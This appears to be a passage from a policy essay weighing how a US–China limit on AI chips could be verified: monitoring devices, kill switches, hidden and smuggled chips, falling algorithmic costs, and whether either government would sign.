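China has already objected to the idea of American chips that send information to someone else. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "back doors" in the H20, after American legislators proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors or kill switches. The regulator may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Huawei, but any government would have reason to worry about foreign chips that a rival could switch off.

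Plan A asks both governments to accept that. A kill switch would also be a target for hackers, and a false alarm could destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would prevent one side from acting on a whim but would also let a cheating government block action against itself.

The distrust looks easier to manage for monitoring alone. Engineers from both countries could publish a simple design for the monitoring device, then scan randomly chosen finished devices to see whether they match it. They would not have to trust Nvidia's chips or Huawei's, only the device beside them. Researchers still have to develop a reliable way to compare a scan with a design.

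Ansari argues that inspectors need hardware that shows signs of tampering, and that requiring tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. Nuclear inspectors use seals in a similar way and investigate when one is broken. This standard is sensible for a building that inspectors visit every month. It is less reassuring if a cheat needs only ten hours to train a model, because the training would be over before anyone saw the broken seal.

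### Hidden and older chips

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, but the remaining 1.5% could still be a lot. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had compute equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. 1.5% of that is equal to 30,000 H100s, which is more than the number of older chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, they would need about 63 megawatts, which is hard to hide at one site but easier to hide if spread across twenty.

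The 98.5% estimate also seems high given that a third of China's compute may be smuggled. Beijing could presumably find many of the smuggled chips, since it can search Chinese companies' premises. But Washington would have to take Beijing's word that it had declared them all, because outside estimates of smuggling are too uncertain to check the declared number against.

Plan A answers that a small hidden project would be too slow to matter. In Gan's model, four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so a project with 1.5% of the compute of the open projects would work at about an eighth of their speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Hidden chips also wear out, and the owner could not replace them if inspectors were watching the factories.

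The draft agreement rejects this reasoning because it holds that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. 30,000 H100s could break its limit in less than ten hours. Each position makes sense for the agreement it belongs to. A government that wants to keep a rival from getting ahead can ignore a slow project, but one that believes a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone cannot. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence, so neither side can prove its case.

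Ordinary computers are a smaller worry for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a phone or laptop does not contain one. It adds that linking hundreds of weaker chips works badly because they have too little memory and lose time waiting for one another.

### Better algorithms

Improving algorithms are the most serious problem for a fixed limit. According to research cited in the draft, the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies this rate to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on the day the agreement is signed, and shows how many H100s someone would need to produce an equally good model in three months.

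| Years after signing | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 130 |
| 1 | 43 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 |

After two years the job fits on 16 chips, the largest group the draft allows outside monitored sites. The limit would then have lost its purpose, even if inspectors did their work perfectly. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the arithmetic needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

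MIRI's researchers therefore want to ban the research as well as the training. They think inspectors could monitor a research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But people can do this research without a factory, and interviewing ten thousand of them in two countries would not show what each of them wrote at home. Inspection would be harder still if AI models did more of the research. The research ban looks like the weakest part of the draft, but without it the limit on chips would have to be lowered often.

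Plan A accepts that algorithms will improve and treats this as one reason to finish within a decade or two. Its requirement to publish research would help inspectors and safety researchers, but also a hidden project. The damage during the pause would be limited, because a cheat who copied everything in print would only match everyone else and would have to make any further progress alone.

### Would either government agree?

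Being able to check a limit on AI chips does not give anyone a reason to sign one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side would want to keep. He says Plan A's own analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years at 48%. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. MIRI's researchers also admit that the political will for their draft does not exist.

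Friedman is right to separate the two problems, but they are connected, because better equipment would remove one good reason to refuse a deal. The equipment would also be useful without a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some broad bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. China turned away the H20 partly because it suspected this kind of monitoring, so it would need to help design the devices.

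IFP wants government and industry to build one fully verifiable data centre as a test. Engineers could then try to cheat in it. Before either government gave up any chips, both would learn how much of the cheating the inspectors had missed.
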